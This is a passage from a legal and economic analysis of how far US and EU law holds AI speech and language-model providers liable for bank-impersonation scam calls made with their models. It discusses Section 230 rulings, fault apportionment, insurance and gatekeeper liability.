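- The defendant provides or uses an "interactive computer service", such as a website that many people can reach.
- The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
- Someone else provided that information.

A company does not qualify for Section 230 immunity for information it was responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing, even if a user helped.

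Chief Judge Alex Kozinski (2008) defined "developing" in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*. Roommates.com matched people looking for a room with people who had one to spare. It required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and it used the answers to filter listings. Housing groups sued for discrimination. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to protect the questions, the profiles built from the answers, or the filters. Because almost any website helps users develop content in some loose sense, Kozinski limited the exception to a site that "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A site that offers only "neutral tools", such as an open comment box, keeps its protection, according to the digital-rights group EFF's summary of the case.

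### A speech model that reads a script

The closest ruling to the case of a synthetic voice reading a customer's script involves Stratics Networks, which delivered prerecorded messages to people's voicemail without ringing their phones. One customer used the service to send more than 23 million pitches for debt relief in four months of 2020. The government sued Stratics for knowingly assisting illegal telemarketing, under the same rule it later used against XCast Labs. In *United States of America v. Stratics Networks Inc* (2024), the US District Court for the Southern District of California permanently dismissed that claim because of Section 230.

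A hosted speech model should meet the first element. The statute covers software that transmits or translates content if it gives multiple users access to a server. The Stratics judge found it irrelevant that the recipients heard the messages on a phone instead of a computer. A developer of an open-weight model fits this definition less well, because someone who downloads the files can run the model without access to the developer's servers.

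On the second element, the judge found that the government was treating Stratics as a publisher because the telemarketing rule applies only to calls that sell something, so liability depended on the messages' content. At the hearing, the judge asked whether Stratics could have identified the illegal messages without reviewing their content, and the government's lawyers suggested no way to do so. A scam victim's claim also depends on content, since a call from a real bank in the same voice would be lawful. But the Telephone Consumer Protection Act prohibits unwanted artificial-voice calls regardless of content, so Section 230 is a poor defence to claims under that Act, though a speech provider can still argue that it did not make the call.

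The third element is harder for a speech provider to meet. Stratics only delivered recordings that its customers had made, whereas a speech model makes the recording. Whether this contributes to the illegality depends on which part of the call is false. When a p1bot affiliate types that he is calling from the victim's bank, the lie is in the words he supplied. A ready-made voice makes the lie more convincing, but it would do the same for an honest message. When a model clones the voice of the victim's sister, much of the lie is in the voice, and the model produced the resemblance. A court could reasonably protect the provider in the first case but not the second. The Speechify complaint involves both kinds of falsehood, because the testers supplied every script but the service also cloned voices.

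In CallFlow, GPT-4o-mini writes the sentences that the ElevenLabs voice reads. ElevenLabs can still argue that someone else wrote those words, whether a court would attribute them to OpenAI or the platform operator. OpenAI could not make that argument when its own backup voice was reading its own model's text.

Since Zeran v. America Online (1997), courts have generally applied Section 230 even to services that knew about the unlawful material, which is the law's worst feature for victims. The claim in Stratics failed even though the complaint alleged knowledge. A speech provider that had been warned, and so looked badly exposed under the telemarketing rule, might therefore escape that rule entirely. But Stratics is one trial judge's decision, and other courts are free to disagree.

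### A language model that writes the words

The clearest rulings on AI-written fraud come from two lawsuits against Meta over advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. Scammers used the ads to bring investors into WhatsApp groups, pushed up the price of a stock and then sold their shares. Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in San Francisco decided both cases on 24 March 2026, with opposite results.

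In Bouck v. Meta, investors alleged that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to generate some of the false text and images. Judge Seeborg refused to apply Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' input, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta", according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. Meta had argued that its tools were neutral. The judge replied that the law lets a service structure its users' information but not "create the information itself", as quoted in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026).

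In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2026), in the same US District Court for the Northern District of California, financial advisers sued Meta after scammers used their names and faces in ads. They alleged only that Meta had delivered the ads and promoted them to likely victims. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had chosen to make the false endorsements, but he allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

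Using a language model to write a fake bank employee's replies is much closer to Bouck. The platform operator tells the model to pose as the bank, but the model composes each false sentence in response to what the victim has just said. This reasoning contradicts the FTC's view in the Rytr reversal that AI-generated drafts were the customer's work, though the commissioners were not applying Section 230.

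The table applies these rulings to the components of a fraud platform. The results are predictions because no court has ruled on any of these uses in a scam call.

| What the model does | Most relevant ruling | Is the provider protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes the victim's words | Stratics | Probably, since the words are the victim's |
| Reads a typed script in a ready-made voice | Stratics | Probably |
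| Reads a script in a clone of a real person's voice | Forrest v. Meta (2024), where tools that changed how scam ads looked could cost Meta its protection | Doubtful |
| Composes replies from the operator's instructions | Bouck | Probably not |
| Speaks in a voice that the provider tuned for a known fraudster | Roommates.com | No |

Providers' remaining general argument is that a model only "remixes" what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argues that this should fail when the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it, as with a sentence telling a particular customer about an invented transaction. Courts have also rejected a similar argument about data. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a ruling that the data company LiveRamp was the provider of dossiers it had compiled, although the facts in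 them came from elsewhere.

Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not protect a chatbot's own output, according to the magazine Reason. Character.AI did not raise the defence in the Garcia case, Fortune (2025) reported, though a company facing a wrongful-death suit would normally use any defence it thought might work. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers chatbot output, so the report in Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026) that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots seems premature. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (August 2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, still called it a question of first impression for the newest AI features.

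The same survey shows that using AI to moderate content carries less legal risk than using it to write content. In Ryan v. X Corp. (2024), a California federal court held that a platform kept its protection when it moderated with AI. A speech provider should therefore be able to use software to screen scripts and keep its Section 230 protection, much as Congress intended after the Prodigy case. Elsewhere the trend is against platforms. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that TikTok's recommendations of other people's videos were TikTok's own expression. If a company is responsible for choosing a video, it is hard to see how it could avoid responsibility for a sentence its model wrote.

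### What a victim gains by getting past the defence

In June 2026, however, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case in Bouck because a federal statute bars most class actions under state law over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The investors had argued that Meta helped to create the false ads, which made their suit one about Meta's own misstatements. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. Goldman uses the term "Ninth Circuit switcheroo" for cases in which plaintiffs defeat a Section 230 defense and then lose on other grounds.

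The securities statute would not affect someone who gave a password to a fake bank employee. Such a victim could use two parts of the March ruling that the June dismissal did not reject on their merits. Seeborg held that the investors did not need a special relationship with Meta to sue for negligence, because Meta had allegedly done more than sit idle while fraudsters used its platforms. That would help a scam victim establish a duty of care, though the bar on recovering pure economic loss would remain. He also refused to let Meta plead ignorance on the ground that software had reviewed the ads, since Meta had chosen to use it. Goldman criticises Seeborg for giving too little attention to whether a company knows what its software has processed. The criticism seems fair, and a model provider would press it hard, because software processes nearly everything its customers send.

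On 10 August 2026, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against rulings that had denied it Section 230 protection. Judge Nguyen's opinion treated Section 230 as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A provider in the western states that loses on Section 230 at the start will therefore usually have to disclose documents, and perhaps go to trial, before it can appeal. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *section 230* pages, argues that this removes the law's main benefit, ending bad cases early. His concern is reasonable for small websites that cannot afford a long case. For the 30 victims in the example case, the ruling makes a settlement more likely, because the provider's legal costs could quickly exceed the $120,000 they lost.

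### Criminal law, state law and claims about design

Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, so prosecutors could charge a participating provider with wire fraud without addressing who wrote the script. This exception covers only prosecutions, so a victim generally cannot avoid Section 230 by basing a civil suit on a criminal statute.

States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but it bars liability under state laws that conflict with it, including criminal laws. In 2016 a California judge dismissed pimping charges against Backpage's executives on this ground, and the later convictions came in federal court. Florida's proposed penalties for companies whose AI takes part in crimes would face the same objection if prosecutors used them against a company whose model only reads text aloud. The objection would be much weaker if the model had composed the words.

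There is also an exception for intellectual property. The Ninth Circuit limits it to federal rights such as patents, copyrights and trademarks, which is why it did not help the advisers in Suddeth. The Third Circuit also counts a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's identity. A person whose cloned voice appears in a scam call might therefore have a claim in Pennsylvania that would fail in California.

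Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. This worked in Lemmon v. Snap (2021), which concerned the same Snapchat speed filter as the Georgia case. The Ninth Circuit allowed a suit by the parents of young men killed in a crash because the parents blamed a feature that Snap itself had built. People whose photographs the chatbot Grok turned into sexualised images are now suing its maker, xAI, arguing that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed", according to ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* A lawyer quoted there says the old defence of merely hosting users' content "is falling apart".

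A speech provider should not rely on that yet. In Doe v. Grindr (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected design claims that amounted to complaints that the app failed to block users' communications. The court has treated duties that don't require reviewing content more favourably. In 2019 it upheld a Santa Monica ordinance that barred booking sites from processing reservations for unlicensed homes, since the sites could comply by checking a register.

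By that reasoning, a victim could sue a speech provider for failing to verify its customers' identities. A claim that the provider should have noticed a customer posing as a bank is riskier, because noticing requires reading the scripts. Yet proof of a connection to the bank was the safeguard most likely to have stopped the example platform. The victim's lawyer could argue that the provider should have asked every business customer at sign-up which company it would speak for. Even if the operator lied, the provider would have had an answer to check.

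### The First Amendment

Model providers also argue that the First Amendment protects what their models produce. In Garcia, Judge Conway was not ready to accept this at an early stage. The companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as Futurism reported. Defenders reply that the public also has a right to receive information, and that without protection a government could dictate what chatbots may say about politics, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*.

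The First Amendment concern is serious for chatbots in general, but it offers little protection to a company involved in a scam call. The Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. In Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates (2003), it let a state sue fundraisers who had allegedly lied to donors about how much of their money would go to charity. A provider that knowingly helps a fraudster has no stronger claim to First Amendment protection than the fraudster does.

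An unaware provider is in a stronger position. In Smith v. California (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they did not know the contents, because the threat of liability would lead them to stock only books they had read. A provider could make the same objection to strict liability for anything a customer has its model produce. However, a provider that defends the output as its own speech weakens any argument under Section 230 that the customer supplied it.

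### The EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 protects three activities:

- **Conduit:** carrying information that a user supplies, without starting the transmission, choosing the recipient, or selecting or changing the information. An internet access provider does this.
- **Caching:** keeping temporary copies to make delivery more efficient, again without changing the information.
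- **Hosting:** storing information at a user's request, as a social network does.

A host is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about. When someone claims damages, the host must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Once it knows or becomes aware, it keeps the protection only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it. A notice counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the protection ends, the victim still needs a claim under national law, because the DSA itself does not make the host liable. Such a claim is difficult in Germany for purely financial losses.

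If the warned provider qualified as a host under the DSA, a report based on the platform's own code would probably be precise enough to trigger its duty to act, and a month of inaction would end its protection. An American speech provider could ignore the same report and might still rely on Section 230. The DSA also prohibits governments from requiring intermediaries to monitor everything, and an intermediary does not lose protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content.

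Whether a generative model fits any of the three categories is disputed. The conduit and caching categories probably do not fit, because turning a prompt into an answer, or text into speech, changes the information. Supporters of hosting protection point out that users supply the prompts and that providers store conversations for them. The recitals of the EU's AI Act also state that an AI system can be an intermediary service or part of one, and mention chatbots that search the web.

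The objection is that the protection applies to information supplied by users, while the model produces the answer. The EU's Court of Justice has denied hosting protection to companies that play an active role in the content, for example by improving how sellers' offers appear (L'Oréal v. eBay, 2011). Generating the whole text is surely a more active role than improving how an offer appears. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an order against xAI over a false claim that Grok generated about a campaign group, treating the claim as the company's own.

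The objection seems right for a language model that composes a caller's replies. A speech provider that stores a customer's finished clips has a better argument, because the customer at least supplied the words. But that argument would cover only the storage, and a victim could still complain that the provider generated the clip.

The European Union has since brought ChatGPT under its strictest rules for online platforms, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* (2026). The designation shows that the DSA can apply to a chatbot service, but it does not settle who counts as the source of the chatbot's answers. It also covers the consumer service, while fraud platforms buy models through a separate developer interface.

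### New payment rules for platforms

The EU is about to make some online companies pay for fraud that they leave in place. Under its new Payment Services Regulation, if a fraudster poses as a bank through what appears to be the bank's own channel, such as a faked caller number, and tricks a customer into paying, the bank must refund the customer. The customer must promptly report the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and it may refuse only if it reasonably suspects fraud or gross negligence by the customer, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). Customers who pay someone posing as a relative or police officer do not get this refund.

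The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that an online platform is liable to a bank that has refunded fraud victims if the platform was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Negotiators considered broader liability for technology companies but dropped it. According to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), payment companies still have a right to recover losses from hosting providers that store illegal content which leads to fraudulent payments.

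A bank could rarely use that right against a model provider. If the example platform imitated a German bank and its phone number, the bank might have to refund the whole $120,000, but the fraud would have happened in live calls, with no advert or web page to remove. The bank would have a more plausible claim against a speech provider that kept a fraudster's saved clips available after a report, though it would have to show that the clips led to the payments. Any provider that claimed hosting protection under the DSA would also make it easier for a bank to treat it as a host under the payment rules.

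The regulation gives telephone and internet companies a separate duty to detect and stop impersonation fraud on their networks, including faked numbers. It also sets conduct rules for very large platforms and search engines when they help to present or distribute payment services. Those rules could affect ChatGPT but have little relevance to an AI voice sold to a call centre.

None of this is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the text on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament's economic committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks probably cannot use the new right against platforms before autumn 2028.

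## Dividing the loss along the supply chain

A court that finds a model provider liable still has to decide how much the provider pays. Each victim in the example case lost $4,000. The criminals deserve most of the blame but are unlikely to pay anything. The two providers could owe each victim a few hundred dollars or the full $4,000, depending largely on which state's law applies.

### How courts split $4,000

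In most American states, the jury gives each party that contributed to a loss a percentage of the fault. Suppose it gives the criminals 90%, the speech provider 6% and the language-model provider 4%.

Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage of the loss. The speech provider owes $240 and the language-model provider $160. If nobody can find the criminals, or they have no money, the victim recovers $400 and loses the other $3,600.

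Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $4,000 from any liable defendant, but no more than $4,000 in total. The California Supreme Court explained in DaFonte v. Up-Right (1992) that each defendant had to cover what the others failed to pay, however small its own share of the fault. The language-model provider could therefore have to pay the full amount despite bearing 4% of the blame. Across the 30 victims, it would then pay $120,000 instead of $4,800.

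When the criminals disappear, several-only liability leaves the victim to bear their share of the loss, while joint liability shifts it to a company that did far less wrong. Many states have compromised between the two rules. California's voters limited joint liability in 1986, but only for harms such as pain and distress. The limit does not affect economic damages, which section 1431.2 of the California Civil Code defines to include "objectively verifiable monetary losses." A stolen $4,000 is such a loss, so California's rule favors scam victims. Texas's rule is worse for them, because a defendant there generally owes more than its own share only if the jury assigns it more than half the fault.

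### Comparing carelessness with crime

Some courts think a jury should not compare a careless company's fault with a deliberate criminal's. The Indiana Supreme Court set out both sides of the argument in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). In 2005 Joseph Pryor robbed and murdered James Santelli in his room at an Indianapolis-area motel. The motel's owner had hired Pryor about a month earlier without asking about his criminal record, and gave him a master keycard. Pryor walked out after two days, but the owner never cancelled the card. The jury valued the loss at $2.07 million and put 97% of the fault on Pryor, 2% on the owner and 1% on Santelli, so the owner owed $41,400.

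The trial judge found the split contrary to the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on the percentages, and the Indiana Supreme Court upheld that order. The court had earlier upheld a verdict that blamed a careless landowner more than the attacker, because the crime might never have happened if the landowner had acted. A jury might likewise assign model providers much more than 10% of the fault.

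Santelli's estate wanted the owner to pay Pryor's share of the damages as well. It relied on Section 14 of the Restatement (Third)'s volume on apportionment, under which a defendant that fails to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong owes the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The Indiana Court of Appeals adopted that rule in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2012) because the owner's only fault was failing to prevent a foreseeable crime. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected it because the state's legislature had told juries to count intentional acts when they divide fault and had abolished joint liability in these cases.

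Courts in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota have read their statutes in much the same way. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have reasoned that a careless defendant should not reduce what it owes by blaming the criminal it had a duty to guard against. If a court excluded the criminals and kept the providers' shares in proportion, the speech provider would bear 60% of the loss and the language-model provider 40%.

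| Rule | Speech provider | Language-model provider | Victim recovers if the criminals pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several only | $240 | $160 | $400 |
| Joint and several | Up to $4,000 | Up to $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Restatement, Section 14 | Up to $3,840 | Up to $3,760 | $4,000 |
| Several only, with the criminals left out | $2,400 | $1,600 | $4,000 |

Section 14 suits a claim that a provider should have checked whether a customer really worked for a bank, because the only purpose of the check is to prevent fraud. But a judge who knows that a provider 6% at fault could have to pay 96% of the loss may be more reluctant to recognise a duty.

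Legislatures can also change how fault is divided. Under a 2025 Georgia law, courts presume that the criminal bears most of the fault when a property owner fails to prevent a crime, according to Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025). The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for such laws, adds in *Comprehensive Tort Reform* that the judge must order a new trial if the jury assigns the criminal an unreasonably small share. The law covers premises, not AI services, but AI providers would benefit from a similar one.

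So far this section has covered only carelessness. A provider that knowingly joins in the fraud usually owes the whole loss, even in states that have otherwise abolished joint liability. North Dakota, for example, keeps joint liability for people who act "in concert". The participating provider would therefore owe $120,000 almost anywhere. A victim suing the warned provider has a strong reason to plead aiding and abetting instead of negligence, because in a several-only state the claim might be worth $4,000 instead of $240.

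English and German law are simpler for victims, who can generally recover the whole loss from any one of the wrongdoers who caused it. The wrongdoers then settle among themselves how much each should bear.

### Claims between the defendants

A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually sue the others for the excess, a claim called contribution. If the speech provider paid a victim $4,000, it could claim $160 from the language-model provider and $3,600 from the criminals. Because the claim against the criminals is worthless, some states divide their share among the parties that can pay, in proportion to fault, so the language-model provider would owe $1,600 instead of $160. Indiana allows no contribution in cases like Santelli, and has little need for it, because each defendant there pays only its own share.

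A defendant can normally seek contribution only from a party that was itself liable to the victim. In a case like CallFlow's, if Section 230 protects the company whose model read the script aloud but not the company whose model wrote it, the language-model provider could owe the full $4,000 and have no solvent party to share it with. Yet a jury might well have thought the cloned or ready-made voice did more to deceive the victim than the script did.

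Many states also protect a defendant from contribution claims if it settles with the victim in good faith, which gives each provider a reason to settle first. Besides the victim, a bank that has refunded a customer may try to sue in her place.

### What contracts and insurance change

Providers write contracts to push losses onto their customers. In its *Amended Complaint* (2025) against a group of alleged criminals, Microsoft set out its terms for customers who use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Customers are responsible for any use that breaks the agreement. They may not claim to be from a company or government body without its permission, or impersonate anyone to get information, so a fake bank call breaks both rules.

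These terms give Microsoft a good reason to close an account, but they do not stop a victim from suing, because she never agreed to them. A cap on liability does not bind victims either, for the same reason. Software companies commonly limit what they owe a customer to the fees it paid over some period, often a year, which in the example case would be $36,000 across the two providers. That cap would limit a claim by the platform operator, who is not going to bring one, but not the 30 victims' claims for $120,000.

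Business customers often indemnify their suppliers, meaning they promise to cover the suppliers' losses. An AI provider can't count on an indemnity from the operator of a fraud platform, who may have signed up under a false name. It has a better chance of collecting from a reseller or another real company, so contracts do more to divide losses among honest businesses than between a provider and a criminal.

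Insurance may pay some of what a provider owes, but it generally excludes deliberate wrongdoing, so a provider that took part in the fraud should expect none. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many insurers use, has also offered three exclusions for generative AI. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the insurance agents' association Big I, these remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. They make little difference here because a stolen $4,000 is none of those things, but they would matter if the victim suffered a bodily injury, such as a heart attack during the call.

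Errors and omissions insurance, which covers a business when its faulty work costs others money, is more likely to pay. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology companies' versions could cover liability from software errors. But in 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for such policies, which applies to any use or development of AI. An AI company with that exclusion would have almost no cover for its main business.

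Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted these exclusions. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, predicted that 95% would use Verisk's immediately, though he was selling a product to fill the gap in coverage. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, still did not know by July 2026 how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles coverage disputes, told the magazine that some insurers might charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them.

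Testudo covers third parties' financial losses from AI errors, but it does not offer this cover to companies that develop models or customise them for a particular application, because it considers developers already covered by technology errors-and-omissions policies. That will remain true only while insurers keep AI in those policies. A large developer could pay $120,000 from its own funds, but a company with ten employees might be unable to, and the victim's recovery would then depend on the insurer.

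### Proving which model spoke

To recover anything from a provider, a victim must first show that the provider's model was used in the call. She typically knows the time of the call, the number on the screen (which may be false) and roughly what the voice said.

A list of a platform's components may not show whose product was used on a particular victim. CallFlow has a main voice from one company and a backup from another, so knowing that a call came from CallFlow does not establish which of them the victim heard. Group-IB had the operator's leaked code, which most victims will not have. Even that code shows only what the software could use, not what it used on a particular call.

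The providers' records are better evidence if they still exist. The victim could match the speech provider's text or the language-model provider's transcript against a recording or details such as her name. The time of the call alone would not be enough to identify her conversation, because a platform like CallFlow may be holding 30 at once.

Microsoft said in its complaint that it stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and stored none for approved customers who had switched abuse monitoring off. Thirty days is a short time to keep evidence for a lawsuit. The example platform defrauds about one person a day, so records of the first victim's call would be gone by about the time the thirtieth victim lost her money. Billing records probably last longer, but they show only that an account was busy, not what victims were told.

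A victim's lawyer should write to the likely providers straight away, because an American company that reasonably expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence, and courts can penalise it for deleting any. Once the suit begins, the victim can demand records from a defendant and subpoena them from others. Federal privacy law prevents some online services from giving private litigants the contents of customers' messages, and it is unclear how far it applies to model providers. Police can get a warrant for those messages, which is one reason for victims to report the fraud even when they do not expect an arrest.

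If the logs are gone, old cases offer limited help. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not tell whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury. A scam victim could try the same argument against two speech providers, but she would have to show that both were careless towards her, and normally that she had sued every provider whose voice it might have been. Statistics are a weak substitute for logs, because many judges would want some evidence about her call even if the main voice spoke on nine calls in ten. The problem shrinks if all 30 victims sue together, since an error about one call matters much less to the total.

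### When the key is stolen

When a criminal uses a stolen API key, the key's owner becomes another innocent party to the case. The owner pays for the model, the provider runs it, and the victim of the phone scam loses her savings.

Microsoft discovered in July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to generate prohibited images. In December it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and two months later it named four of them, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and divides it into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. Fraud platforms have a similar structure, although this network made sexual images, often of celebrities, rather than scams.

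The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and members of the network began blaming one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft also asked for damages, but the court doesn't seem to have awarded any. The suit showed that a plaintiff can sue without knowing the defendants' names and use the court's power to demand records to find them. Microsoft could afford to do that, but a person who has just lost $4,000 generally can't.

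Microsoft's customer agreement, read literally, puts the loss on the key's owner, who is responsible for "any use" that breaks the terms. At most, this divides the loss between those two companies. A victim could sue the owner for negligence if, say, its programmers had accidentally published the key, which Microsoft names as a common way for keys to leak. The motel's uncancelled master card is a fair comparison. But the owner has even less connection to the victim than the provider does, and the bar on recovering pure economic loss protects it too.

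The provider's position depends on whether it should have noticed the theft. Some thefts are hard to miss. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, has seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. But even large thefts can go unnoticed. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that METR, a research group that tests AI models, lost $600,000 worth of credits after attackers stole a key in March 2026, and that nobody realised for weeks. The platform in the example case spends only $3,000 a month, which is easy to overlook on a big company's account.

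A provider should be able to spot a change in what an account does more easily than a change in its bill. If a furniture retailer's key is suddenly used to make 10,000 calls in a bank's name, the provider can compare them with the account's history, which it couldn't do for a new customer. A provider that receives a report of a stolen key also has little excuse for delay, because it can replace the key in minutes and the account's owner will probably welcome this.

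### Resellers and voice-agent builders

Many businesses buy a finished phone agent from a company, here called a builder, that has already connected the speech and language models. A fraudster can do the same, and the builder then sees more than either model provider, because the script, both halves of the conversation and often the numbers dialled pass through its system.

That should raise the builder's share of the fault and lower the providers'. A jury might assign 90% of the fault to the criminals, 7% to the builder, 2% to the speech provider and 1% to the language-model provider. In a several-only state, the victim would get $280 from the builder, if it has the money or insurance, and $120 from the two providers together. In a state with joint liability, the providers would have to make up whatever a bankrupt builder could not pay, which gives them good reason to care who their resellers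 are.

Microsoft's code of conduct already requires customers who build applications on its AI services to take steps to detect fraudulent users, both at sign-up and later, and to make clear that a synthetic voice is synthetic. A customer that ignored those duties would have broken its contract, and the provider could seek reimbursement from it if a victim won a claim against the provider. But a provider that imposed the duties and never checked whether customers met them would itself look careless.

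Warnings also work differently when there is a builder in the middle. If a security firm reports a fake bank voice, the speech provider may see only the builder's account, which also carries the calls of hundreds of dentists and hotels. The provider should pass the report to the builder and expect a prompt answer, because closing the account would cut off those businesses and doing nothing would let the fraud continue. If the builder is then slow to respond, it deserves most of the blame. Microsoft's procedure is to email the customer about confirmed abuse and, except in severe or repeated cases, usually let it explain or fix the problem. That is sensible with an honest builder, but it tips off a customer who is running the fraud.

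A company that only resells access sees less than a builder, but it may be the only honest party in the chain that has the name the fraudster gave. The developer would keep far more control if resellers attached a separate identifier to each customer's requests, because it could block one customer without cutting off the rest.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of the operator's calls, so it is very difficult to prove that the operator used that model. The victim would need the operator's computer, his code, or an audio expert who could recognise the model's voice even if the operator had altered it.

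The developer's knowledge also matters less. If a security firm tells the developer that a particular platform runs on its model, the developer can't stop the calls, so its position isn't really comparable to that of the warned provider in the example case. A victim would have to argue that releasing the model was itself careless, or that the developer left out a protection it could have built in. She would face the same objections about duty, intervening crime and financial loss as she would against a hosted provider, and her facts would be weaker on nearly all of them.

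How much a developer owes depends heavily on the rule for dividing the loss. If a victim lost $4,000 and a jury assigned 1% of the fault to the developer and 99% to the criminals, the developer would owe $40 in a several-only state and $4,000 under joint and several liability. It could face the same demand from victims of every platform that used the model, and it would have no way to limit the number of claims. That is a strong argument against applying joint liability to developers who have given up control of their models, unless they released the model for fraud or promoted it for that use.

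A company that rents the operator a computer to run the model might bear some of the loss if it ignored a credible report, though it probably cannot see the calls without inspecting its customer's machine. A company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers through its own interface is a hosted provider like any other, whoever trained the model, so it should bear the share of the loss that the developer would have borne as the host.

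## How liability changes a provider's spending on safeguards

The threat of a lawsuit improves a provider's safeguards only if they cost less than the liability the provider expects to face without them. For routine screening, expected liability under American law is probably far below the cost. In the example case, screening that costs $5,000 a month would prevent about $108,000 of losses, but a provider that considered only its own finances would still not buy it. Heavier liability could change that, but some forms would also lead providers to turn away honest customers, and others would reward them for not looking for fraud.

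### Paying for accidents

Steven Shavell developed much of the standard economic theory of liability and surveys it in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Suppose a company spends x on care, and an accident causing harm h then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises. The cost to society is x + p(x)h, the spending on care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this cost. Some accidents still happen at x*, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they do.

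Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident it causes. Its expected bill is x + p(x)h, the same sum that society wants to minimise, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires x*, a company that meets the standard spends x* and pays no damages. A company that spends less pays for its accidents, and its total expected bill is higher. Either rule leads the company to take the right amount of care if it pays for the whole harm and the court sets the right standard.

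In the example case, the two model providers can be treated as one company with 1,000 customers, one of whom is the platform operator. Screening costs $5 per account per month and stops the operator nine times out of ten. With screening, the expected monthly cost is $17,000, made up of $5,000 for the checks and $12,000 for the fraud they miss. Without screening, it is $120,000. A provider that had to compensate every victim in full would screen under either rule.

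Under negligence, the victims bear the remaining $12,000 because the provider was careful. Under strict liability, the provider pays it and would probably add about $12 a month to each customer's bill. Economists often count such a price rise as an advantage. Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence leads to too much of a risky activity, because the seller doesn't pay for the harm that remains when it takes proper care. But here a dentist running an appointment line would pay the same surcharge as a fraudster, and the dentist is more likely to leave.

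A more useful advantage of strict liability is that the court needs to know only how much harm occurred. Under negligence, it must also work out how much care was appropriate and how much the company took. The negligence standard therefore leaves out any precaution the court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, in Shavell's example. A provider's equivalent might be how attentively an analyst reads the tenth abuse report of the day. Strict liability's advantage matters a good deal here because providers publish so little about their safeguards.

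American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, such as blasting. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. That argument is hard to extend to a cheap synthetic voice that thousands of call centres use. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues for dropping the requirement that the activity be uncommon, but even then a victim would have to show that selling synthetic speech is dangerous enough.

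### When to make a third party pay

Shavell's basic model concerns someone who causes the accident. A model provider is in a different position, which the law professor Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, made the subject of a theory. Gatekeeper liability is liability for private parties who can disrupt someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the classic examples. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes Kraakman's four conditions for using it, which in plainer words are:

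- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoers do not deter it.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
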